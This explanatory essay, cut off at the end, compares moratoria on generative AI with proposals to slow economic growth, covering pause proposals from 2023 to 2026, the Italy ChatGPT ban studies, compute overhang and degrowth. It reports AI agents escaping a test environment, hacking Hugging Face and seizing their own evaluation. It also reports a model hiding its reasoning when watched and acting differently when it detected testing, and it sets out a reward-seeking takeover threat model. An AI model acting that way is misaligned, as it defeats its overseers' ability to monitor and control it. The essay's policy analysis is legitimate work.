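# Pausing AI or pausing growth: what a moratorium on generative AI would and would not address

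## Background: two kinds of pause

An AI pause is a temporary halt to training new AI models, releasing them, using them, or building the computing capacity they run on. A general slowdown is a deliberate slowing of economic growth or technological change across all fields. People who want an AI pause think AI is dangerous enough to need separate treatment, and they don't propose slowing the rest of the economy. Those who want a general slowdown think expansion itself is dangerous and see AI as one recent product of it.

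The two proposals are not usually rivals. Few authors want a general slowdown instead of an AI pause, and most critics of growth who write about AI want both or consider an AI pause incomplete. Advocates of slower AI development are less sympathetic to slowing growth, and some of the best known are enthusiastic about growth. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wants AI companies to slow down but also expects AI to "greatly accelerate economic growth rates" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

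### Terms

A moratorium, or pause, halts a defined activity until a set date or until a condition is met. The standard example is the six-month halt to training proposed in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US think tank. A ban has no planned end. In *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), the US senator Bernie Sanders demands both an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning an artificial mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a "prohibition" on superintelligence that would lift once there was broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. Despite its name, this prohibition is a moratorium, though possibly a very long one, because it has a condition for ending.

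Generative AI produces text, images, code, sound or video from a prompt. The most familiar example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was one of them in March 2023, but by the autumn of 2026 GPT-6 Astra had taken its place. The two categories only partly overlap. A small image generator that runs on a laptop is generative AI but not frontier AI, so a moratorium on generative AI would cover many systems that the 2023 letter did not.

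Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Developers run large amounts of data through the model and gradually adjust the parameters to reduce its errors. In the first stage, pretraining, a language model learns to predict text; later stages, such as reinforcement learning, reward it for doing tasks well. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at the Stargate data centre in Texas, according to an interview in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Deployment is putting a trained model to use, as when ChatGPT answers a customer's question. Halting only training would leave all existing models in operation.

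Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model, supplied for instance by the thousands of Nvidia chips in a large data centre. It matters to pause proposals because it is easier for outsiders to measure than intelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested applying the halt to training runs above some compute threshold, on the ground that the total computation in a run is a good proxy for a model's power. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer has published, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023. Anyone can run a copy, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

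GDP growth is the yearly rise in gross domestic product, usually adjusted for inflation. GDP is the market value of all final goods and services that a country produces. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles its output in a little over 23 years.

### The AI pause, 2023 to 2026

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, with independent audits. The request was narrower than much of the public argument suggested. It did not cover other AI research or products already on the market, and the institute described its target as "a very small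 pool of actors". The institute conceded that the regulation it wanted would take longer than six months, but hoped a pause would build the political will for it. The letter has since collected more than 31,000 signatures.

No leading laboratory stopped. Anthropic released Claude 2 that July, and Google announced its Gemini models in December. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, within four months. In the same set of answers, the institute explained that the laboratories might like a pause but felt competitive pressure to go on. Amodei has argued instead that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone to a significant degree, and researchers would have had little to study. This is a fair point about alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.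 It is weaker against the letter's other purpose, because governments could have set up regulators and auditing rules without a dangerous model to experiment on.

In 2023 Anthropic made a conditional promise to halt work that might be dangerous. It loosened the promise in early 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Bloomberg reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*. That June two of its senior staff, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, called for a system that would let governments and developers jointly decide to slow or temporarily pause AI development. They compared it with the control of nuclear weapons but admitted that AI would be harder to control, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever cheats during a pause may gain the lead.

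The discussion was fairly abstract until July 2026. OpenAI was testing a large group of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment without internet access. More than 1,000 of them found a way out, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, to find out how the test scored them. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and later 1,386. *Pacing the Frontier* warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing frontier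 AI development, but not to use them yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, published the day after the letter.

Sanders went much further on 3 September, when he announced legislation for his pause and ban. (He had also called for a moratorium on building AI data centres, which has its own bill.) Amodei published his essay nine days later and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had persuaded him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He thought an extra year or two for alignment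 research would greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, because coordination between competitors can run into legal trouble.
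3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also promised to admit evaluators. None of the steps is a moratorium, and Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. Sanders objected to this, replying in remarks reprinted by Alaska Native News that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not merely ease off the accelerator. The governments whose cooperation the third step requires were unreceptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

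OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models that month, after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it set teams of agents to break out of their own restricted environments, and they succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws they found and tightened its network restrictions, but it decided for itself when this work was sufficient. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year and had not verified OpenAI's fixes, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security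 overhaul* (2026).

In early October more than two dozen researchers published a plan to pause the training of frontier models for about ten years. Chipmakers would stop producing chips capable of training such models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the plan, explained it to Nautilus. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits that none would cross until researchers could monitor and understand AI behaviour better. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is when predicting the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations,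 so a lower figure is better. He named no figure or starting date for the limits, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

On 30 November Anthropic announced its own delay, moving the pretraining of its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its parameters against theft, and Anthropic may extend it if progress is disappointing. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Amodei called six weeks substantial in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI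 guardrails*). Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days from every developer, and to give the government power to halt the development of any model too powerful to contain easily (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*). The difference between the two waits probably reflects how long Anthropic thinks one company can wait if its competitors do not.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that carried the announcement, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei means a halt to AI development as such. Anthropic's delay has a defined activity, a date and a condition for extending it, so it is a moratorium in the ordinary sense, though a small one that binds only one company. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day by Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman, favours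 limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

By the end of November 2026, companies had paused parts of their own work for days or weeks. Neither the American nor the Chinese government had ordered a halt to frontier training. The Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, which made American safety legislation more likely, but Trump still opposed broad restrictions.

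### The older debate over growth

The argument for slowing the whole economy is half a century older. In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens published *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. The study used a computer model to project how population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources would affect one another under different assumptions. It concluded that if the trends of the time continued, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most likely outcome was a sudden fall in population and industrial capacity. Economists such as Robert Solow objected that the model left out prices, which rise when a resource grows scarce and lead people to use less of it and look for substitutes. The dispute continues today, with the case against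 growth made by related schools of thought including degrowth, which calls for a planned, democratic reduction of energy and material use in rich countries, with redistribution. Much of the 1970s debate was about whether new technology could overcome the limits to growth. With AI, critics of growth have a different worry, that the pursuit of growth is driving the development of a dangerous technology.

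People in the AI industry supply some of the evidence for that worry. Amodei writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and the employees' letter describes intense competitive pressure on both companies and countries. The Los Angeles Times reported that when Anthropic loosened its promise to pause, it explained that policy had shifted away from safety and towards competitiveness and economic growth. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a few unencumbered companies racing for market share and investors' cash are likely to produce the worst outcomes. But Karpf proposes regulating the industry, not shrinking the economy. Competition also does not require growth. Companies can fight over a market that is not growing, and states may want powerful AI for military reasons whatever their growth rate.

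It is not always clear which problems come from AI and which come from the economy that builds it. In the July attack, AI agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. This looks like a problem with AI, and a halt to training more capable agents would at least keep it from getting worse. But the pressure to train the next model before anyone has understood the last one may come from somewhere else, and it could outlast the halt. Other harms are even harder to attribute. The Future of Life Institute lists discrimination, the concentration of economic power, damage to workers and environmental degradation among the effects of AI systems, but all of these existed before AI.

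## What a moratorium on generative AI would reach and what it would leave in place

AI companies develop training methods, train a model with them, test it, release it, and then run it for customers. A moratorium can interrupt any of these activities, and people who call for "a pause on AI" often don't say which. Most proposals since 2023 would leave ChatGPT running, although Rodriguez (2026) observes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that many people who hear "slow down AI" picture someone shutting ChatGPT down.

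### Four versions

A training halt stops developers from training models above some level of size or capability. The Future of Life Institute asked for one in 2023. Businesses can keep finding new uses for existing models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, most participants in a 2023 debate among forecasters and AI-risk activists had in mind a government ban on models that use more training compute than GPT-4. Under that ban, smaller models and new applications of existing ones would stay legal or go through a regulator.

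A release halt stops companies from offering new models to the public, but they can still train and test any model and use it themselves, for instance to write code or to do research on its successor. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for such research only delays that use.

Under a use halt, the public loses access to models already in service, but developers can still train new ones. Italy imposed a small halt of this kind in 2023.

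A total halt would stop all work on generative systems, inside companies as well as outside. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) comes close to proposing one, but its "Halt" would apply only to frontier AI. Development and deployment of frontier systems would stop worldwide until the field has justified confidence that it can continue without catastrophic risk, which Barnett and Scher think could take decades. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default.

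The training halt is the hardest measure to define. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that companies would exploit the definition of a frontier model, for example by building models that have fewer parameters than GPT-4 but use them more efficiently. Later developments support her. Since 2024 developers have gained a good deal of capability from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer before they answer, and a limit on the size of the pretraining run would restrict neither. The researcher Nathan Lambert went further on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a September 2026 podcast episode, arguing that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

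### Generative systems and dangerous systems

A training halt would not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because those models are already trained, and a release halt would come too late. A use halt or a total halt would make it illegal to run them, but governments would have to search private computers to enforce the ban. People could therefore keep using the best open-weight model available on the day a moratorium begins, for good or ill.

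The height of that floor depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models. The lag has varied a lot. Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version performed at about the level of GPT-4, in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4 came out. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, the model R1 roughly matched. If developers outside the moratorium keep publishing, the floor rises until it reaches the level at which the closed models were halted. As a first estimate, that would take as long as the lag. It could take longer, because some open-weight developers train partly on the output of closed models and would have no new closed models to draw on.

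The other hard cases are systems that a moratorium on generative AI would mostly miss:

- **A recommendation algorithm** predicts which post or video a user will look at next and ranks existing material accordingly. It produces no text or images, so none of the four versions covers it. Some newer recommenders do use the same architecture as language models, with the user's next action in place of the next word. A law that defined generative AI by its architecture would catch these, and a law that defined it by its output would not.
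- **A credit-scoring system** estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay a loan, often with statistical methods much older than ChatGPT. It is small, and no version applies to it. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless classes credit scoring as high-risk, because a bad score can shut a person out of housing or a loan.
- **A protein-design model** such as RFdiffusion, which researchers at the University of Washington published in 2023, starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a protein structure remains. Image generators work in the same way. It is plainly generative in the technical sense, but it produces neither text, images, code, sound nor video, and its training took far less compute than GPT-4's. Most drafts of a moratorium would overlook it, though the same kind of tool might help design a medicine or a toxin.
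- **A robot controller** turns camera images and sensor readings into movements. Older controllers have nothing to do with generative AI. Some recent ones are language models with extra training, which write out motor commands as if they were words, and a total halt would probably stop work on those.
- **An autonomous weapon** finds and attacks targets without a human decision about each one. Israel's Harpy, a drone that homes in on radar transmitters, has done this since the 1990s with no language model on board.

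The word "generative" classifies systems by what they produce, which is only loosely related to how much harm they can do. A total halt on generative AI would cover an image generator on a laptop but not a weapon that chooses its own targets. It would also cover the most capable general-purpose models, which can write working attack code and act on their own for hours. Advocates worried mainly about those models would do better to say "frontier AI" and define it by tested abilities. Those worried about unfair credit decisions need a law that covers credit decisions whatever software the bank uses.

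### Harm before release: the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test. No customer had asked for the attack, and no criminal had obtained the model. The agents ended up in control of OpenAI's local systems and of the evaluation itself, according to thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

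A release halt would not have prevented the attack, because testing would have continued, and neither would a use halt. A training halt would have helped only if it had started before OpenAI trained the model behind the agents. Of the four versions, only a total halt covers a model already in testing. A release halt could even increase the risk of such attacks, because companies would keep their most capable models in testing for longer, and the tests that reveal dangerous abilities give a model the chance to use them.

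Developers also learn less from testing than they used to. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. When it learned that someone was reading its reasoning log, it wrote much less there. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway, which a halt on releases would have prevented.

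Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks a similar incident with a much more capable model could be hard for humanity to recover from. Developers train models by rewarding high scores, he argues, and a model may keep pursuing them in the real world. When a task is hard enough, the surest way to a high score can be to take control of the scoring system, and keeping that control may require further break-ins. thezvi accepts that this could happen but notes that many readers will doubt the last step, and lists milder outcomes in which the model might stop once it had its reward, or people might notice in time to reverse the damage. The July incident supports the first part of Christiano's argument, since the agents did go after the scoring system, but it is much weaker evidence for the escalation.

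The incident also changed who was asking for a slowdown. The writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk that as late as mid-August the public and politicians were agitated mainly about data centres. As more reports of the attack came out, this general hostility to AI merged with the older fear of losing control of it, and people who had distrusted AI-safety researchers as part of Silicon Valley began to ally with them. The resulting coalition wants protection from many different things, and a single moratorium is unlikely to protect against all of them.

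### The harms one by one

The clearest case for a moratorium is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals at odds with human interests and people can no longer stop them. Barnett and Scher rate this risk as high under light regulation like today's and low under their Halt. The ratings are their own judgement, but a model that nobody trains can't escape human control. A halt on releases does much less, because AI companies could still automate their own research with unreleased models, which is Christiano's main worry. Even a halt on training protects only while it lasts, unless researchers learn something in the meantime that makes the next models safer.

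The risk of cyber misuse depends on who has access to the newest models. A release halt keeps them from criminals, but also from defenders who could use them to find and repair flaws first. It doesn't remove the tools people already have. Christiano describes a theft risk specific to a release halt. If a company built a very powerful system and then delayed its deployment for safety reasons, there is a good chance that someone would steal the system or the techniques behind it. He thinks the leading companies' security is too weak to prevent this. A training halt has less of this problem, because a thief would find only models the public can already use.

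Delay is more useful against biological misuse. Barnett and Scher expect that highly capable open models would help malicious people develop biological weapons, which they consider much easier to make than to defend against. A software company can send out a fix within days of learning about a flaw, while a new vaccine usually takes much longer. Delaying the release of these AI models by two years could therefore give health authorities time they would put to use. But a release halt written for chatbots would not cover specialised protein-design models, which would need a separate clause.

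A moratorium would come late for fabricated media, because open-weight models can already make pictures and imitate voices well enough for a forger's purposes. A halt on use would shut down the convenient commercial services and stop a lot of casual abuse, such as fake nude pictures of classmates. It would do little about an organised disinformation campaign that runs models on its own computers.

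Authors and artists object on copyright grounds that companies copied their works to train models that now compete with them. A halt to training would interrupt the copying for new models, and a halt to use would interrupt the competition. Neither would compensate anyone for past copying, which is a matter for courts and legislators.

The harm to jobs comes from employers using models, and a training halt would let them keep using the ones that exist. Rodriguez thinks today's models alone could still transform science, medicine and the economy. If this is right, a training halt would limit how far automation could go, but years of job losses (and gains) would still follow. A use halt would directly protect threatened jobs for as long as it lasted, but the economy would lose whatever the models contribute to output.

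Generative AI uses electricity to train models and to serve customers. Halting only training may hardly reduce total consumption, because data centre owners can switch most of the chips to serving customers. Halting both would sharply cut AI's share of electricity use, but the data centres would remain and could be used again when the moratorium ended.

Surveillance depends mostly on systems that recognise faces, read number plates or track phones. No version of the moratorium covers these systems, because they classify and match data rather than generate content. Language models add to surveillance because they can read and summarise intercepted messages far more cheaply than people can, but a halt on public use would not bind an intelligence agency with its own copy of a model.

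A moratorium could either reduce or increase the concentration of power. Quintin Pope, another participant in the 2023 debate, considered this concentration the biggest threat from AI. He argued that models may be more loyal subordinates than humans, and that they let the rich and powerful turn money into intelligence more efficiently than before. He favoured rules that help small laboratories catch up. A training halt at the frontier would help them because everyone below the threshold could keep going, although the leaders would keep their revenue and data centres. A release halt might concentrate power further by leaving the best models with a few companies and whichever governments they serve. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a harmful and lasting political order as medium under a Halt, the same as under light regulation.

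Climate change comes from burning fuel and clearing land across the whole economy. A total halt would remove the emissions of AI data centres but leave the rest. It would also prevent whatever AI might contribute to cleaner technology.

| Harm | Version that helps most | How much | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Training halt; total halt if existing models are already dangerous | A lot | While it holds, and afterwards if research has caught up |
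| Cyber misuse | Release halt | Moderately, for new tools only | Until someone steals or publishes a comparable model |
| Biological misuse | Release halt that includes protein-design models | Moderately, perhaps a lot | Until someone steals or publishes a comparable model |
| Fabricated media | Use halt | A little | While it holds, and only for commercial services |
| Copyright | Training halt for copying, use halt for competition | Partly | While it holds; no effect on past copying |
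| Jobs | Use halt | A lot where AI is already replacing workers | While it holds |
| Electricity use | Total halt | A lot, for AI's share | While it holds |
| Surveillance | Use halt, for the reading of messages | Hardly at all | While it holds, and not for states with their own models |
| Concentration of power | Training halt | Uncertain | Until rivals have caught up |
| Climate change | Total halt | Hardly at all | While it holds |

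The entries follow from the mechanisms above, and nobody has measured most of them. A halt on use would reduce different harms from the ones that worry advocates of a halt on training. People who fear for their jobs and people who fear extinction can therefore sign the same petition for "a pause" while wanting different laws.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The closest thing to an experiment was Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. The country's data protection authority blocked the service on 1 April 2023, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The authority lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI had responded to its concerns. The ban was conditional and halted only the use of one product in one country. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available.

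Two economists at Monash University in Australia saw a chance to measure what the loss of ChatGPT did to people's work. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, collected the public activity of 8,193 programmers on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Of these, 1,786 were in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

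effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

The second bracket removes changes that affected everyone, such as the approach of Easter. The method assumes that without the ban, Italian activity would have moved in parallel with activity elsewhere.

Italian developers' output reportedly fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. That figure refers only to releases, the publication of finished versions of a program, which are rare. On an average day, about 2.4% of the programmers who listed an employer or other organisation published one, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on GitHub did not change significantly. Programmers who listed no affiliation showed no significant effect on any measure.

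Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that Italians were getting around the ban. A virtual private network, or VPN, makes a user appear to be in another country, and Tor hides a user's location by routing traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point index than an estimate, based on other EU countries, of what they would have been without the ban. The difference averaged about 21 points over the week. The number of people using Tor bridges, which are entry points that are hard for firewalls to detect, rose by roughly 9%. The two economists concluded that programmers lost time looking for a way back to ChatGPT before finding one.

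A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It covered more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the four working days before the ban and the first four after it. Their main measure was now whether a programmer produced any output on a given day. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of output, except that Italians closed fewer "issues" (bug reports and requests for improvements).

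Surprisingly, less experienced programmers, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, produced more without ChatGPT. Their probability of producing any output on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points, from an average of about 23%, and project owners accepted a larger share of these programmers' proposed changes. The increase in acceptance and the result for one of the three measures of quantity remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. Experienced programmers kept up their overall output but closed fewer issues, and their output fell slightly in a comparison of people working on the same project.

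Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time on wrong answers they couldn't recognise. They cite an analysis in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly, and users missed the errors 39% of the time. They also say ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. Either way, the interpretation of the ban changed from one in which it briefly halved output to one in which it barely affected total output and helped some people.

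A third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Productivity, measured as the total number of new projects, saved changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% during the ban. The use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. Beginners lost the most productivity, the opposite of the 2024 result.

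Bonabi and colleagues reasonably argue that four days are too short to judge work that runs in cycles of design, coding and testing. Their estimate is probably the better guide to a ban that lasts for weeks, although a longer window also allows more time for other events to affect Italy but not France or Portugal. The studies also differ in their outcome measures and control countries, so the length of the window may not explain the whole disagreement. A loss of around 6% is plausible for open-source programmers in 2023, under a ban that many people could evade and that left Copilot running. It would be a poor estimate for 2026, when AI agents write a large part of the code at some companies.

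The clearer lesson for a moratorium is that people may try to evade it. Italy's halt covered a single website, and within one working day people were looking for ways around it. A worldwide halt on use would stop people from getting access through other countries, but not from using downloaded models. Italy's experience has little bearing on a halt to training, which would take no product away and so leave ordinary users with nothing to evade.

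### Compute overhang

The best-known technical objection to a training halt is that it could make later progress more sudden. Astral Codex Ten sets out the argument. AI improves partly because chips get better and cheaper, and partly because researchers find more efficient ways to train. A halt slows the search for better methods a little, because researchers have fewer large models to try them on, but chipmakers keep improving their chips. When the halt ends, every company can use the accumulated computing power at once.

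Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Effective compute here means the hardware available for one training run multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. If both normally double every year, each year's model uses four times the effective compute of the last. Suppose that during a two-year halt on training, hardware still doubles each year but efficiency grows by a factor of only 1.5. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9 over the two years, compared with 16 without the halt, so the halt does cause a delay. But the first model trained afterwards uses nine times the effective compute of its predecessor, instead of the usual four.

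The objection is that the larger step is more dangerous than the faster schedule. With small steps, developers encounter each new kind of failure in a model that is still fairly weak, and can correct it before the next one appears. After a large step, they may encounter several at once in a model that is much harder to control.

The strength of the objection depends on how the moratorium is designed. Companies that can't train larger models would have less reason to buy chips, although demand from existing customers would sustain many orders. Governments could also halt the production of training chips, or lift the limit gradually. In the example, a limit that rose fourfold a year would restore the old steps. Belrose doubted that governments would have the patience, arguing that political pressure to lift the moratorium quickly would build as countries outside it caught up.

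Since 2023 the accumulated chips have gained a second use, because companies now run AI models as researchers and can run more of them with more chips. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discussed a feedback loop in which better models use a fixed stock of chips ever more efficiently to build still better models, so that ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil gave this a probability of 10 to 20% over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. If Kokotajlo is right, a stock of idle chips at the end of a moratorium is more dangerous than the 2023 argument assumed. But the feedback loop would also run without a moratorium, which is why Kokotajlo wants to slow the companies down.

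After a long halt on releases, the public would suddenly get models that developers had improved privately for years. A halt on use would not cause such a jump in training, because training would have continued throughout.

### What the time would be for

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, has asked what people would do with the extra time a pause would give them. A pause has drawbacks, including delayed medical advances, so it wouldn't be worthwhile if it accomplished nothing. Advocates have given several answers.

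The oldest proposed benefit of a pause is time for alignment research. Astral Codex Ten accepts this benefit but thinks, like Amodei, that a halt in 2023 would have used the time poorly, because researchers learn more from advanced models. A "surgical" pause would start just before AI became dangerous and last slightly less than the leader's advantage over its most worrying rival, so a country two years ahead would pause for a little under two years. However, people may not recognise the right moment or know the size of the lead.

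Christiano thinks it is time to pause algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in how companies build and train models. He puts the chance of a superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. According to the summary in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he thinks the companies should use the pause to secure their models' parameters and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while the Americans were still building it, and the Americans could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their models going wrong. This is the most concrete answer to Patel's question, because computer security is an established field and a company can hire attackers to test its defences.

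Alignment has no comparable test yet. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and part of his hope is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves. That makes a pause hard to time, because it would have to come after AI systems are capable enough to help researchers but before they become too untrustworthy to use.

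Another answer is to build institutions. In 2023 David Manheim proposed a pause that would last until governments had set up an agency to examine new frontier models, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration examines medicines. Astral Codex Ten expects such agencies to be overcautious, preventing both harm and useful products. Its example is American nuclear regulation, which it wrongly says has prevented any major accident since 1975 by letting nobody build a plant until 2023. A reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down in 1979, and dozens of American reactors came into service in the late 1970s and the 1980s. Such agencies may still be overcautious, and some advocates would welcome that.

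In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026), who works with Kokotajlo, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic pause alone could not provide enough time.

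Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. The subtitle of his discussion with Kokotajlo gives a political reason: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." If voters and governments will tolerate only one pause, pausing before the danger is obvious could rule out a pause later. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate, feared that a pause would last too long. He pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the one on testing nuclear weapons above ground. He warned that an AI pause might continue until it either collapsed, releasing the compute overhang all at once, or needed ever harsher international pressure to sustain it.

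## Proposals to halt growth, technology or expansion in general

People who want to halt "human expansion" may mean population, the use of energy and materials, GDP, innovation, or settlement beyond Earth. These can move in opposite directions. Japan's population has been falling since about 2010 while its GDP has grown slowly, and Britain uses far less energy than in 2000 although its economy is bigger. Most proposals would limit only one or two of the five, so depending on which they limit, they could stop AI completely, make it more expensive, or barely affect it.

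### Population and physical output

*The Limits to Growth* recommended holding population and industrial capital (the stock of factories and machines) constant. In one of its scenarios, births equal deaths from 1975, and from 1990 investment only replaces machines that wear out. The scenario also assumes recycling, pollution control and longer-lasting products. Industrial output per person settles at three times the world average of 1970. In another scenario, which delays such policies until 2000, shortages of food and resources return before 2100.

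This halt had no planned end, and the book covered technology in more detail than the question of who would impose the halt. Meadows and her colleagues thought any activity could keep growing if it needed few irreplaceable resources and did little environmental damage, and they gave basic scientific research as an example. Theoretical work on AI would qualify. Training a frontier model might not, because it takes a large data centre, and with a fixed capital stock someone would have to retire other equipment to make room for it.

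In *Steady-State Economics* (1977), the American economist Herman Daly described how a government might run a steady-state economy. It would auction a fixed quantity of extraction rights for each natural resource and set upper and lower limits on incomes. It would also issue tradable licences to have children, an idea Daly took from the economist Kenneth Boulding. The limits would be permanent, but they would not apply to knowledge, so AI research would remain legal. AI companies would have to bid against everyone else for energy and metals. They could probably outbid most other users, so the economy might have plenty of AI but fewer other goods, such as cars.

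Growth critics have since largely dropped population control. China's one-child policy, which lasted from about 1980 to 2015, showed how much coercion it can involve. Latouche, the French economist who did most to popularise degrowth, calls reducing the population "a false solution". Reducing the population also would not slow AI much, because a shrinking workforce gives employers another reason to automate.

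### Degrowth and GDP

In *A response to Daniel Susskind* (2025), Timothée Parrique, an economist at the University of Lausanne, defends degrowth as a way to reduce ecological footprints without sacrificing wellbeing. He was answering *Growth: A Reckoning*, in which the British economist Susskind argues for using taxes, subsidies and regulation to change the direction of growth.

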